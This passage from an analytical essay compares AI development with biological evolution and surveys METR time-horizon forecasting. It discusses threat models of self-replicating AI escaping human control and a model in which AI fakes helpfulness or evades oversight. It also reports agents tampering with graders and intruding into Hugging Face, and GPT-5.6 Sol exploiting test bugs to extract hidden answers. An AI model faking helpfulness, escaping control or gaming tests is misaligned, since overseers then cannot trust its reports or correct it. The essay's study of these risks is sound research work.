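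Boudry also argues that a language model only appears to deceive, since its future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That seems too strong, because developers choose between models partly by test scores and user ratings, and a misleading answer can raise both. Boudry's better point is that developers retrain models when they notice deception, which selects against the kinds they can detect. Boudry also objects to precaution, arguing that delaying a useful technology leads to deaths too, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

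The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks it plausible that somebody will eventually release one anyway, by accident or on purpose. The two sides mainly disagree about how soon that might happen and how much damage it would do.

### Dogs, chess programs, bacteria and viruses

The dog analogy shows that selection can produce docility, but not that docility lasts once breeding stops. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that return to the wild, notes that domestication can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in nature, but that some still escape and establish themselves. Escaped AI might at first be bad at surviving without people, but it would not necessarily die out.

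Boudry uses chess programs to answer the objection about intelligence. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay any grandmaster without having become harder to control. This is good evidence that skill at a task does not by itself bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about systems that know how people train and select them. Boudry and Friederich say that chess programs lack this awareness, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI that has it.

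The main analogy for the view that AI systems evolve by themselves is antibiotic resistance. Treatment that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and imperfect attempts to remove self-copying AI would likewise leave the copies that are hardest to remove. To take invented numbers, suppose one copy in 1,000 has a trait that helps it hide, and each clean-up removes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait. Copies with the trait make up about 5 per cent of the survivors after one clean-up and 71 per cent after two. The analogy applies only if copies reproduce between clean-ups and pass the trait on, so it doesn't cover a model that its developer can switch off.

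Computer viruses are the closest existing parallel to escaped AI. Defenders have kept up with them for decades without a catastrophe, and Boudry expects defenders with well-behaved AI of their own to keep up with escaped AI too. But most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, as Boudry and Friederich note. Some rewrite parts of their own code, but most improvements come from human programmers, so defenders have mainly been competing with other people. An AI that could study a failed attack and redesign itself would not need human programmers to improve it.

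### Helping people as insurance

None of these analogies covers the case in which AI systems reproduce largely on their own but still need people for something. Lo and Zhao (2026) model this case mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Each AI lineage consists of many running copies that share weights and infrastructure. In each generation (one cycle of training and use), a copy either spends all its resources on making more copies or uses a fraction *c* of those resources to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call copies that provide the service "aligned", regardless of motive.

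Each generation has a probability *p* of a failure that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in the shared weights or the loss of a power supply. People then restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. The lineage can also restore itself, and *a* is its capacity to do so relative to people's.

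Helping costs growth in normal times and protects the lineage after a failure, much as insurance does. The share of helpful behaviour that gives the fastest growth in the long run is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose failures hit one generation in 50 (p = 0.02) and helping costs a tenth of a copy's resources (c = 0.10). If people target perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself, the best share is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent. A lineage that never helped would die out at the first failure. One that always helped would recover five times as many copies after a failure but grow more slowly the rest of the time. Over 49 normal generations and one failure, the lineage that helps 20 per cent of the time outgrows it about 13-fold.

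| Accuracy of targeting | a = 0 | a = 0.05 | a = 0.10 | a = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these costs and risks, helping disappears if people's accuracy falls below about 85.5 per cent, even when the lineage depends on them completely. It also disappears once the lineage's own capacity reaches about 20 per cent of people's, however accurate people are. So AI can stop helping long before it can do without people. More reliable infrastructure makes this worse, because a lineage that seldom fails has less need for insurance.

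Dependence on people is not enough to make selection favour helping either. If people restored all lineages equally, helpful ones would bear the burden of helping while selfish ones shared the benefit.

People can also pay for help in normal times. If they pay helpful copies more than selfish ones, by enough to cover the cost of helping, selection favours helping all the time. At 90 per cent accuracy, the payment must be at least 12.5 per cent of what a copy normally earns. Most commercial AI today probably fits this case, since customers pay for useful answers. The insurance mechanism matters more for services that no individual customer buys, such as public health.

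The model assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently. But copies of the same AI system may well behave alike, in which case a lineage cannot mix the two strategies within a generation. With perfect targeting and the same costs and risks, selection would then favour always helping if the lineage's own capacity were below about 0.6 per cent of people's, and never helping if it were above. The 20 per cent threshold may therefore be far too high.

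### How the insurance can fail

A lineage can become less dependent on people by investing in its own recovery. At 95 per cent accuracy, if human help can restore one copy per copy lost, each unit of resources spent on helping people yields nine units of restoration. Once a unit spent on the lineage's own backups yields more than nine, selection favours backups and helping drops abruptly to zero. Population growth can also reduce helping, without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies and the AI population grows tenfold, *a* also rises tenfold. Raising *a* from 0.02 to 0.20 cuts the best share of helping from 18 to 0.4 per cent, even with perfect targeting.

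Accurate targeting can fail because evaluating AI takes effort, while everyone benefits from the good behaviour that evaluation encourages. Lo and Zhao treat people as either evaluators or free riders and find that evaluators die out when the benefits are fully shared. Private benefits can keep evaluators from dying out, but only if enough people already evaluate. This free-rider problem is the least realistic part of the model, since a government can pay inspectors from taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the outcome.

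AI systems may help people and still not help enough for them to survive. In the model, selfish AI activity harms people more as AI becomes more abundant. If the AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population weakens it, which keeps it from driving people to extinction. If it can grow quickly without people, the human decline can reinforce itself. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point and different random failures, helping reached the level that secured human growth within ten human generations.

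Human control can favour good behaviour too, but harsher penalties do not always work better. An AI in the model can comply, stay openly selfish, fake helpfulness or reproduce outside human control. Suppose evaluators are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and real help reduces growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 and escaping by 20. Compliance then wins only if the penalty removes between 12 and 56 per cent of a misbehaving system's offspring. Above that range, honest systems lose so much to mistaken penalties that fakers overtake them. OpenAI's agents have already tried both faking and escape. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with their grader, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

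The paper presents its thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody has good estimates of the inputs. Selection in the model can be very slow. In three simulated cases, behaviour took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to settle near its long-run level after human control ended. The model leaves out deliberate self-redesign, which could change an AI much faster.

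### Signs of uncontrolled evolution

Regulators would need to recognise a shift from breeding to uncontrolled evolution before it was complete. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose assessing an AI system, together with the tools and software around it, on five properties. The first column below lists these properties, and the other two illustrate how they differ between breeding and uncontrolled evolution.

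| Property | Under human control | Sign of uncontrolled evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A person or company authorises new copies | Systems start copies on computers nobody gave them |
| Heredity | Developers know which weights, prompts and memories pass on | Copies pass on code or memories that nobody tracks |
| Variation | Developers review lasting changes | Systems rewrite themselves and keep the changes unreviewed |
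| Selection | Tests and buyers decide which versions continue | Versions spread because they survive or evade removal |
| Access to the world | Developers limit accounts and tools | Systems obtain their own money, accounts or computing |

Some of these properties already occur in ordinary research. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a method in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Many harmless agents also keep memories and browse the web, so a regulator who simply counted properties would raise many false alarms. Unauthorised copying and selection for survival matter most, because they take the choice of successors away from people.

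Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models, and to meet fixed conditions before release. For example, a system could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke every variant and test that shutdown works. These are mostly yes-or-no rules, and the proposal sets no numerical threshold for when a system is too evolvable.

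A useful measure would be the average number of further copies an unauthorised copy makes before somebody removes it. If the average is below one, the population dies out. If it is 1.2, the population grows about sixfold in ten generations. Growth alone would show only that the AI can spread. To show that it was evolving, researchers would need evidence that copies surviving a clean-up were harder to remove the next time and that their descendants inherited the difference.

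Lo and Zhao's model suggests measuring two more things while people are still in control: how much of a system's operation recovers from an outage without human help, and how often evaluators mistake a system that only looks helpful for one that is helpful. Lineage records could also show whether variants that resist shutdown leave more successors, a relationship that Price's equation expresses as a covariance. But an escaped system would keep no such records for regulators, so investigators would have to find its copies and reconstruct their ancestry, as biologists do with viruses.

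## How the constraints on AI compare with those on organisms and technologies

Viruses make so many copying errors that selection must constantly remove harmful mutations to keep their genes intact, whereas a model's weights can be copied any number of times without changing. An analogy between AI and living things can therefore hold for only some of the limits on change. Technologies are often a closer match, because engineers also design them and borrow from rivals.

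| Limit | Organisms | Technologies and economies | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and time | Larger species multiply more slowly | Large plants take years to build | Larger models need more power, or more time on the same chips |
| Copying errors | Errors limit the length of a genome | Plans copy well, but know-how copies badly | Weights copy exactly, but redesigns can fail |
| Information | Choosing one ancestor out of n gives log₂ n bits | Sales show which product won, but seldom why | Feedback on every token in pretraining, but often one bit per attempt in reinforcement learning |
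| Population | Chance beats small advantages in small populations | Often a few large firms | Few frontier developers, but many trials inside each |
| Borrowing | Common in bacteria, rare in animals | Licences, hiring and imitation | Published methods, copied code and rivals' outputs |
| Past choices | New traits build on inherited ones | Early adoption can lock in a technology | Chips and software favour established designs |
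| Linked parts | One gene can affect many traits | More linked parts can slow improvement | Gradient descent changes all weights together, but people still change designs by trial and error |

### Energy and generation time

Kleiber's law holds that an animal's metabolic rate rises with roughly the 3/4 power of its body mass, so a cat that weighs 100 times as much as a mouse uses only about 32 times as much energy. According to *Life's universal scaling laws* in Physics Today, the pattern extends over 27 orders of magnitude. Heart rates fall and life spans rise with the 1/4 power of mass.

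The exponent relating metabolic rate to body mass varies across life. *Dynamics of starvation and recovery predict extinction risk* gives 2/3 to 3/4 for animals, about 1 for single-celled organisms with a nucleus, and about 1.76 for bacteria. The cause of the scaling is unsettled. In flatworms, *Body size-dependent energy storage causes Kleiber's law scaling of the metabolic rate* attributes Kleiber's law to larger worms storing more energy, which makes their cells heavier, rather than to a slower metabolism in each cell.

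Larger species also multiply more slowly. Glazier (2026), in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, cites data on 42 species, from viruses to mammals, in which the maximum rate of population growth is proportional to body mass to the power of −0.26. A 60-kilogram deer weighs 3,000 times as much as a 20-gram deer mouse, so its population should grow at most about an eighth as fast. Females of the two species may have the same number of daughters over a lifetime, but the mouse matures sooner. Glazier doubts that energy use determines these growth rates and thinks mortality explains them better.

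Training time rises much faster with size in AI models than lifespan does in mammals. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much text, and so 100 times the compute, which would take 100 times as long on the same chips. By the 1/4-power rule, a mammal ten times as heavy as another lives only 1.8 times as long.

A developer can complete a training run with 100 times as much computation in about the same time by using 100 times as many chips, whereas an animal cannot grow up in a week by eating 100 times as much. If the smaller run drew 10 megawatts, the larger one would draw about 1,000 on the same type of chip, roughly as much as the largest AI site now in operation. There is also a limit to how much time a developer can save by adding chips, because training steps have to happen in order and extra chips eventually stop making each step faster.

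Copying a model is quick. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer a model with 1.6 trillion four-bit weights, or 800 gigabytes, in about 11 minutes. Every deer has to grow from a single cell, but a trained model can run on any suitable chips without being trained again. Energy therefore limits how often developers can train new large models and how many copies they can run, but hardly limits copying itself.

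### Copying errors

In organisms, mutation keeps adding faulty copies of genes while selection keeps removing them. The share of faulty copies settles where the two effects cancel, a state biologists call *mutation–selection balance*. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that this balance can break down if a molecule is too long.

Suppose the best version of a self-copying molecule has L letters and makes *a* copies for every one that a mutant makes. If each letter has a probability μ of being wrong in the copy, the chance of a perfect copy is Q = (1 − μ)^L. Ignoring mutations that restore the original, the best version's share of the population settles at

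(aQ − 1)/(a − 1).

With a = 2 and one error per 1,000 letters, this share is 48 per cent for a molecule of 300 letters and 10 per cent for one of 600. Above 692 letters the formula gives a negative number, and the best version disappears even though it still copies itself twice as fast as its rivals. This limit, the *error threshold*, is about (log a)/μ letters, so a tenfold lower error rate allows a molecule ten times as long. Cells can have much longer genomes because their enzymes repair most errors.

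Frequent errors also change which variant wins. One variant may copy itself quickly but have mutants that mostly fail, while another copies itself more slowly but has mutants that work nearly as well as it does. If mutations are common enough, the slower variant wins. Biologists call this *survival of the flattest* because, on a graph with fitness as height, the slower variant sits on a lower, flatter peak than the faster one.

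Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population on such a peak:

λ = f (2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2).

Here f is the fitness at the top of the peak, d is the number of traits that vary, and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation's size to the peak's width. Suppose two traits vary, and a narrow peak has f = 2 while a flat peak ten times as wide has f = 1.2. If a typical mutation is as large as the narrow peak is wide, the population on the narrow peak multiplies by 0.76 in each generation and the one on the flat peak by 1.09. If mutations are a tenth of that size, the population on the narrow peak grows faster, multiplying by 1.81 compared with 1.19 on the flat peak.

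In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) put two populations of a livestock virus in competition. One replicated faster, but a typical harmful mutation reduced its fitness by about 44 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the other. The faster population won under normal conditions, but the more robust one won when the researchers added more than about 30 micrograms per millilitre of a chemical that causes mutations. A second chemical had the same effect. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* points out that the flattest variant, meaning the one most tolerant of mutations, is also the fittest at such mutation rates, because tolerance of mutations is part of fitness.

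Eigen's threshold does not limit the size of an AI model. A computer can detect a damaged file by recalculating a short check number and then fetch the damaged part again, so a trillion weights can be copied as reliably as a thousand. AI systems face problems like those of organisms when a successor is a redesign rather than a copy. About half of the new agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment could no longer edit code. If successors had replaced their parents instead of joining them in an archive, each parent would have needed almost two successors on average to keep its line going.

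Something like survival of the flattest could occur among open models, which people compress, fine-tune and merge. A model that still works well after these changes might leave more useful descendants than a slightly better model that breaks easily. Counting descendants would not be enough to test this, because people also adapt popular models more often.

### How much a choice can teach

Choosing one survivor from n equally likely candidates supplies at most log₂ n bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A breeder who picks one animal out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits, and picking one out of a million supplies only about 20.

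Whole populations can do better than this. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves that an asexual population of N individuals can gain at most N × C bits per generation, where C measures how unequal the individuals' fitness is. If one individual produces the entire next generation, C and the gain are both log₂ N, so the gain is far below the bound. Weak selection on many genes at once uses differences in fitness more efficiently. In one simulation, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits with a C of only 0.0012 bits per generation. Older, stricter limits on the speed of evolution hold only for strong selection.

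A developer who keeps one of ten saved models is selecting as a breeder does, and gains 3.3 bits of information. Pretraining supplies far more. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, each token carries about 2.8 bits that the model did not predict. Most of this is inherently unpredictable, but by the Chinchilla formula about 0.36 bits per token are still learnable. A batch of a million tokens therefore contains up to 360,000 learnable bits, though one gradient step will not capture them all. A developer would have to choose from 2^360,000 models to gain that many bits from a single selection.

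Reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards is closer to selection. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) put the useful information at no more than one bit per attempt. Sixteen attempts give about 13 bits at a 25 per cent pass rate, but only 1.3 bits at 1 per cent. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, supplied at most about 5.3 million bits, which is less than a few million tokens of ordinary text carry.

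Yet a few bits can change a model a great deal. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, totalling 208 bits at 16 bits each, in a model with 7.6 billion weights. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent when all the weights were trained. On a test of school arithmetic, training 13 numbers brought the model to 91 per cent with reinforcement learning but only 83 per cent when it learned from written solutions. The size of the gain on that test is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76 per cent in one place and 88 in another. The model may also have seen similar problems in pretraining.

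*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes such results to the kind of information that rewards carry. A reward carries information only about success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns in pretraining has little to do with any particular task. On this view, reinforcement learning works only on a model that already has most of the ability, and it could never teach a language from scratch. The essay calls its argument speculative, but the experiments with tiny updates support it.

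More information still helps when it is about the task. *SRPO* (2026) reports that training with feedback on every token needs 10 to 100 times fewer gradient steps to match the results of training with one final reward. That feedback has to come from a source that already has some information about how to solve the problem, such as a teacher model.

### Small populations and borrowed ideas

In a population of N individuals, a new variant with no advantage takes over by luck with probability 1/N. If it has a small advantage s, the probability is about

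(1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)).

A new variant that is 5 per cent better than the rest has a 15 per cent chance of taking over a population of ten, compared with 10 per cent for a variant with no advantage. In a population of 1,000, its chance is 9.5 per cent, which is 95 times that of a variant with no advantage. As a rule of thumb, selection overcomes chance only when the variant's advantage, s, is well above 1/N, where N is the population size.

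Vertebrates have more mutations per generation than single-celled organisms. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* puts the difference at 100 to 1,000 times per letter of DNA. Biologists have attributed this to vertebrates' smaller populations. In a small population, a gene that slightly raises the error rate does too little harm for selection to remove it, so it can spread by chance. But *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimates that yeast, with an effective population of 10 million, has a mutation rate over 3,000 times higher than this explanation requires, so chance cannot be the whole reason for yeast's rate.

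Only a few companies train frontier models, so the success of a company's general approach is weak evidence of its merits. One failed training run or one good hire can matter more than a method that is 5 per cent better. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random in their simulated market, one of the twenty founders still accounted for 32 per cent of the final population.

However, counting companies exaggerates the role of chance, because each laboratory tries thousands of settings, prompts and data mixtures, and repeats cheap trials to average out the noise. The population of variants is smallest for decisions that only a full-sized training run can test, since nobody can afford many such runs.

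AI developers borrow ideas from one another, much as bacteria can take up DNA from other species. Genes for antibiotic resistance spread this way, whereas animals very rarely acquire genes except from their parents. Alibaba's first Qwen models started from Llama's architecture, and several Chinese companies use the same modified optimiser. Borrowing makes the survival of a good idea depend less on chance, because the idea can outlive the company that had it.

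Ideas move between AI laboratories more freely than genes move between bacteria. A bacterium has to receive a physical piece of DNA that works in its own cell, while a researcher can read about a method and adapt it to a different design. But a borrowed method usually has to be used in a new training run before it improves a model. Merging the weights of two related models is closer to gene transfer, but it is still uncommon. Secrecy also slows borrowing, since the leading American laboratories publish little about how they train their models.

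### Lock-in and linked parts

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how small accidents can decide which of two technologies everyone ends up using, an effect known as *path dependence*. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A 10 points more than B, the other half value B 10 points more than A, and each purchase of a technology adds one point to its value for later buyers, for instance because more people make parts for it. Once one technology is 11 buyers ahead, even buyers who initially favored the other choose it. If the two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, reaching that lead takes 121 purchases on average, and either technology can win. The loser may be the one that would have improved more with wider use.

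In AI, the lock-in Arthur described is clearest in hardware. Chips made for video games gave neural networks, and later the transformer, a lead that any rival design now has to overcome. Lock-in is weaker for the parts of a training recipe that a laboratory can replace in its next run, such as the optimiser. Coding agents may weaken lock-in further by making it easier to rewrite software for an unusual design, but they cannot shorten the years it takes to build a chip factory.

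Interdependent parts can slow a technology's improvement even when nobody is attached to the old design. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of parts, each with a cost. Changing one part changes the costs of d parts, including its own. In each attempt, an engineer picks a part at random, draws new costs for all d parts, and keeps them only if their total falls.

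With a single part whose cost c lies between 0 and 1, a random draw is an improvement with probability c, and it then halves the cost on average. The cost therefore falls by about c²/2 per attempt, which makes it proportional to 1/t after t attempts. When d costs change together, a lucky draw has to be good for most of them at once, and the chance of success shrinks roughly as c^d. The result is

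cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ = 1, a tenfold fall in cost takes ten times as many attempts if d = 1 and 1,000 times as many if d = 3. The total number of parts does not affect this long-run rate.

In real designs, some parts have more connections than others. A part can improve when it or any part that affects it changes, and the easiest change is the one that affects the fewest other parts. The part whose easiest change affects the most others then limits how fast the whole technology improves. If only one or two parts limit improvement, costs stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly.

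McNerney and colleagues checked their formula against simulations but not against a range of real technologies. In their model, engineers also guess at random. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes this model and its predecessors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology, from which engineers learn where to look.

The trial and error in McNerney's model would not work for a neural network's weights, because the right value for each weight depends on millions of others. Gradient descent avoids this problem by calculating how to adjust all the weights together. The model better fits the other choices involved in building a network, which engineers make largely by trial and error. Some of these choices clearly interact. In Patel and Han's experiments, for example, the combined gain from newer data and newer recipes did not equal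 the product of their separate gains.

Many laboratories change one thing at a time, so they miss improvements that need two changes together. Developers reduce this problem by building models from many identical layers, so that an improvement to the layer design can be applied throughout the model at once. Nobody yet knows whether AI recipes are becoming more interdependent, because experiments have shown that parts interact but have not measured the degree of interdependence, d.

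### Whether design changes resemble mutations

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) claims a much closer match between AI and life. It collects 935 ablations (here, removals or changes of one part of a model) from 161 papers published between 2014 and 2024. It treats these as mutations and compares their effects with those of mutations in eight organisms and viruses.

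Of the 568 complete removals of a part, 68 per cent made the model worse, 19 per cent made little difference and 13 per cent made it better. Most effects were small, with a long tail of very harmful ones. After adjusting for average and spread, Spiro finds that the distribution of effects is closest in shape to those for fruit flies and yeast. The proportions of harmful, neutral and beneficial changes are closest to those for two viruses, although only about 4 per cent of the viruses' mutations were beneficial. Spiro attributes AI's higher share of beneficial changes to engineers deliberately searching for improvements, and concludes that the statistical structure of evolution is the same whatever is evolving.

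The data cannot support such a broad conclusion. Researchers usually publish an ablation to show that part of their design is useful, and parts that proved useless in early trials never reached the paper, so most published removals should do harm. Random mutations go through no such filter. A beneficial removal also does not show the advantage of deliberate search, since it means that the engineers had added a part that made the model worse.

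The 13 per cent figure also depends on how Spiro collected the data. None of the 140 ablations chosen by hand improved the model, compared with 15.3 per cent of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. Spiro argues that the automatic method is less biased because it captured a wider range of experiments. But the method could also have recorded false improvements, for example by misreading a test on which a lower score is better.

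The biological side of the comparison has gaps as well. Spiro had data on individual mutations for only two of the eight cases and generated artificial samples for the rest from published summaries. The close matches with fruit flies and yeast both rely on these artificial samples. One measure of the distribution's shape is 0.65 for AI, which is slightly above the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, although the paper describes it as within that range. The paper also says that harm increases with the size of the change, but replacing a part did harm more often (72 per cent) than removing it.

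Spiro gives two further arguments. First, the number of named architectures followed an S-shaped curve between 2012 and 2024, reaching 125, or 88 per cent of its estimated ceiling. But many other processes produce such a curve, and the ceiling depends on which designs people name. Second, researchers invented 14 features, such as attention, three to five times each, much as eyes evolved repeatedly in animals. But the inventors belonged to about 20 research groups that could read one another's papers. Spiro also accepts that the counts are upper limits.

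The remaining finding is that removing a part from a working system usually harms it. Spiro acknowledges that tests of ordinary software give a similarly lopsided distribution, so this may be true of any system made of parts that work together. A laboratory's record of every change it tried, including the failures, would allow a much better comparison with mutations.

### Which constraints AI escapes

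Two of the strongest limits on organisms largely do not apply to AI. Errors do not build up when people copy weights, and a new copy does not have to grow up. Pretraining also avoids the limit of log₂ n bits per choice among n options. These advantages are much smaller when developers choose between whole designs, because each full-sized trial is expensive and developers learn little from its result about why a design won.

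AI is constrained by its need for energy, as organisms are, and by lock-in and interdependent parts, as other technologies are. Chance affects all three, though in AI it mainly affects companies and their largest training runs. Developers can borrow from one another as long as they continue to publish, which makes AI less like animals and more like bacteria or other technologies.

Other constraints apply only to AI. A new base model usually starts from random weights, so its developer has to pay again to teach it most of what the previous model had learned. Training also depends on text that people or other models have written, and on tests that somebody has to design. A model can pass a faulty test and still be useless, whereas a mouse is selected by whether it survives the winter. Exact copying also has a drawback, because identical copies share every fault and leave selection no variation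 to act on.

People can loosen most of the remaining limits on AI by building more chips and power plants or by designing better tests. Natural rates of evolution are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will change.

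## How well the pace of AI progress can be forecast

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a trend in a measure of what models can do, usually METR's *time horizon* (the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work) or the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen steadily enough for people to predict dates from them, but both become unreliable as models approach the limits of the tests they are based on.

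### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon in March 2025. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. A model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success on a task of length t. The curve can be written as

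p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 137 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, which makes k about 0.81. The curve then predicts success on 66 per cent of one-hour tasks and 26 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score them. A two-hour task on this scale is one that takes two hours for a freelancer who has never seen the project. Somebody who works on the project every day may need much less time.

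| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The GPT-5 figure is higher than 137 minutes because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the expansion from 170 tasks to 228 and its effect on the trend.

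| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The doubling time of about seven months was estimated over the whole period, and later models have clearly improved faster than that. How much faster depends on the tasks used to measure them. The new set of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, so progress between these models now appears faster.

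The scale may have exaggerated some of the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easier range from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the horizon still doubled about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

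### Where the tasks run out

METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. According to The Decoder, only five tasks last 16 hours or more, so solving one more of them changes a model's success rate on tasks of that length by 20 percentage points. Small decisions about the analysis also matter more at these lengths. METR (2026) found that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones.

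Cheating has become a bigger problem than either. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than a year and a half of progress at the post-2023 rate. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

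METR (2026) could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly using some evidence from Anthropic. It also cited the long-term trend as one reason to think GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. Relying on the trend is sensible when a model's risks must be assessed quickly, but a measurement that can't be interpreted without the trend can't be used to test it.

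METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. The doubling time might still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The analysis could not test for this bias.

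On 20 November 2026, METR again replaced its tasks, this time with a set that includes much longer ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

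The new set also includes work that needs judgement, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

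Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the tasks AI handles inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A constant ratio would show only that test tasks are tidier than real ones, and would not change the growth rate. Naam also finds that the ratio is growing, which would be a more serious problem for forecasters, but the evidence for OpenAI covers June to October, when researchers may have been giving AI harder work.

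Very long tasks may not make sense as single units of work. Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, but a team can divide a project of several months. If few tasks are truly a year long, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by splitting them up. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply without a comparable jump in ability.

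### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids dependence on one set of tasks. Ho and colleagues, whose method it uses, assume that a model's score on a test is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is large if all the questions are about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models take several of the same tests, a computer can search for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common.

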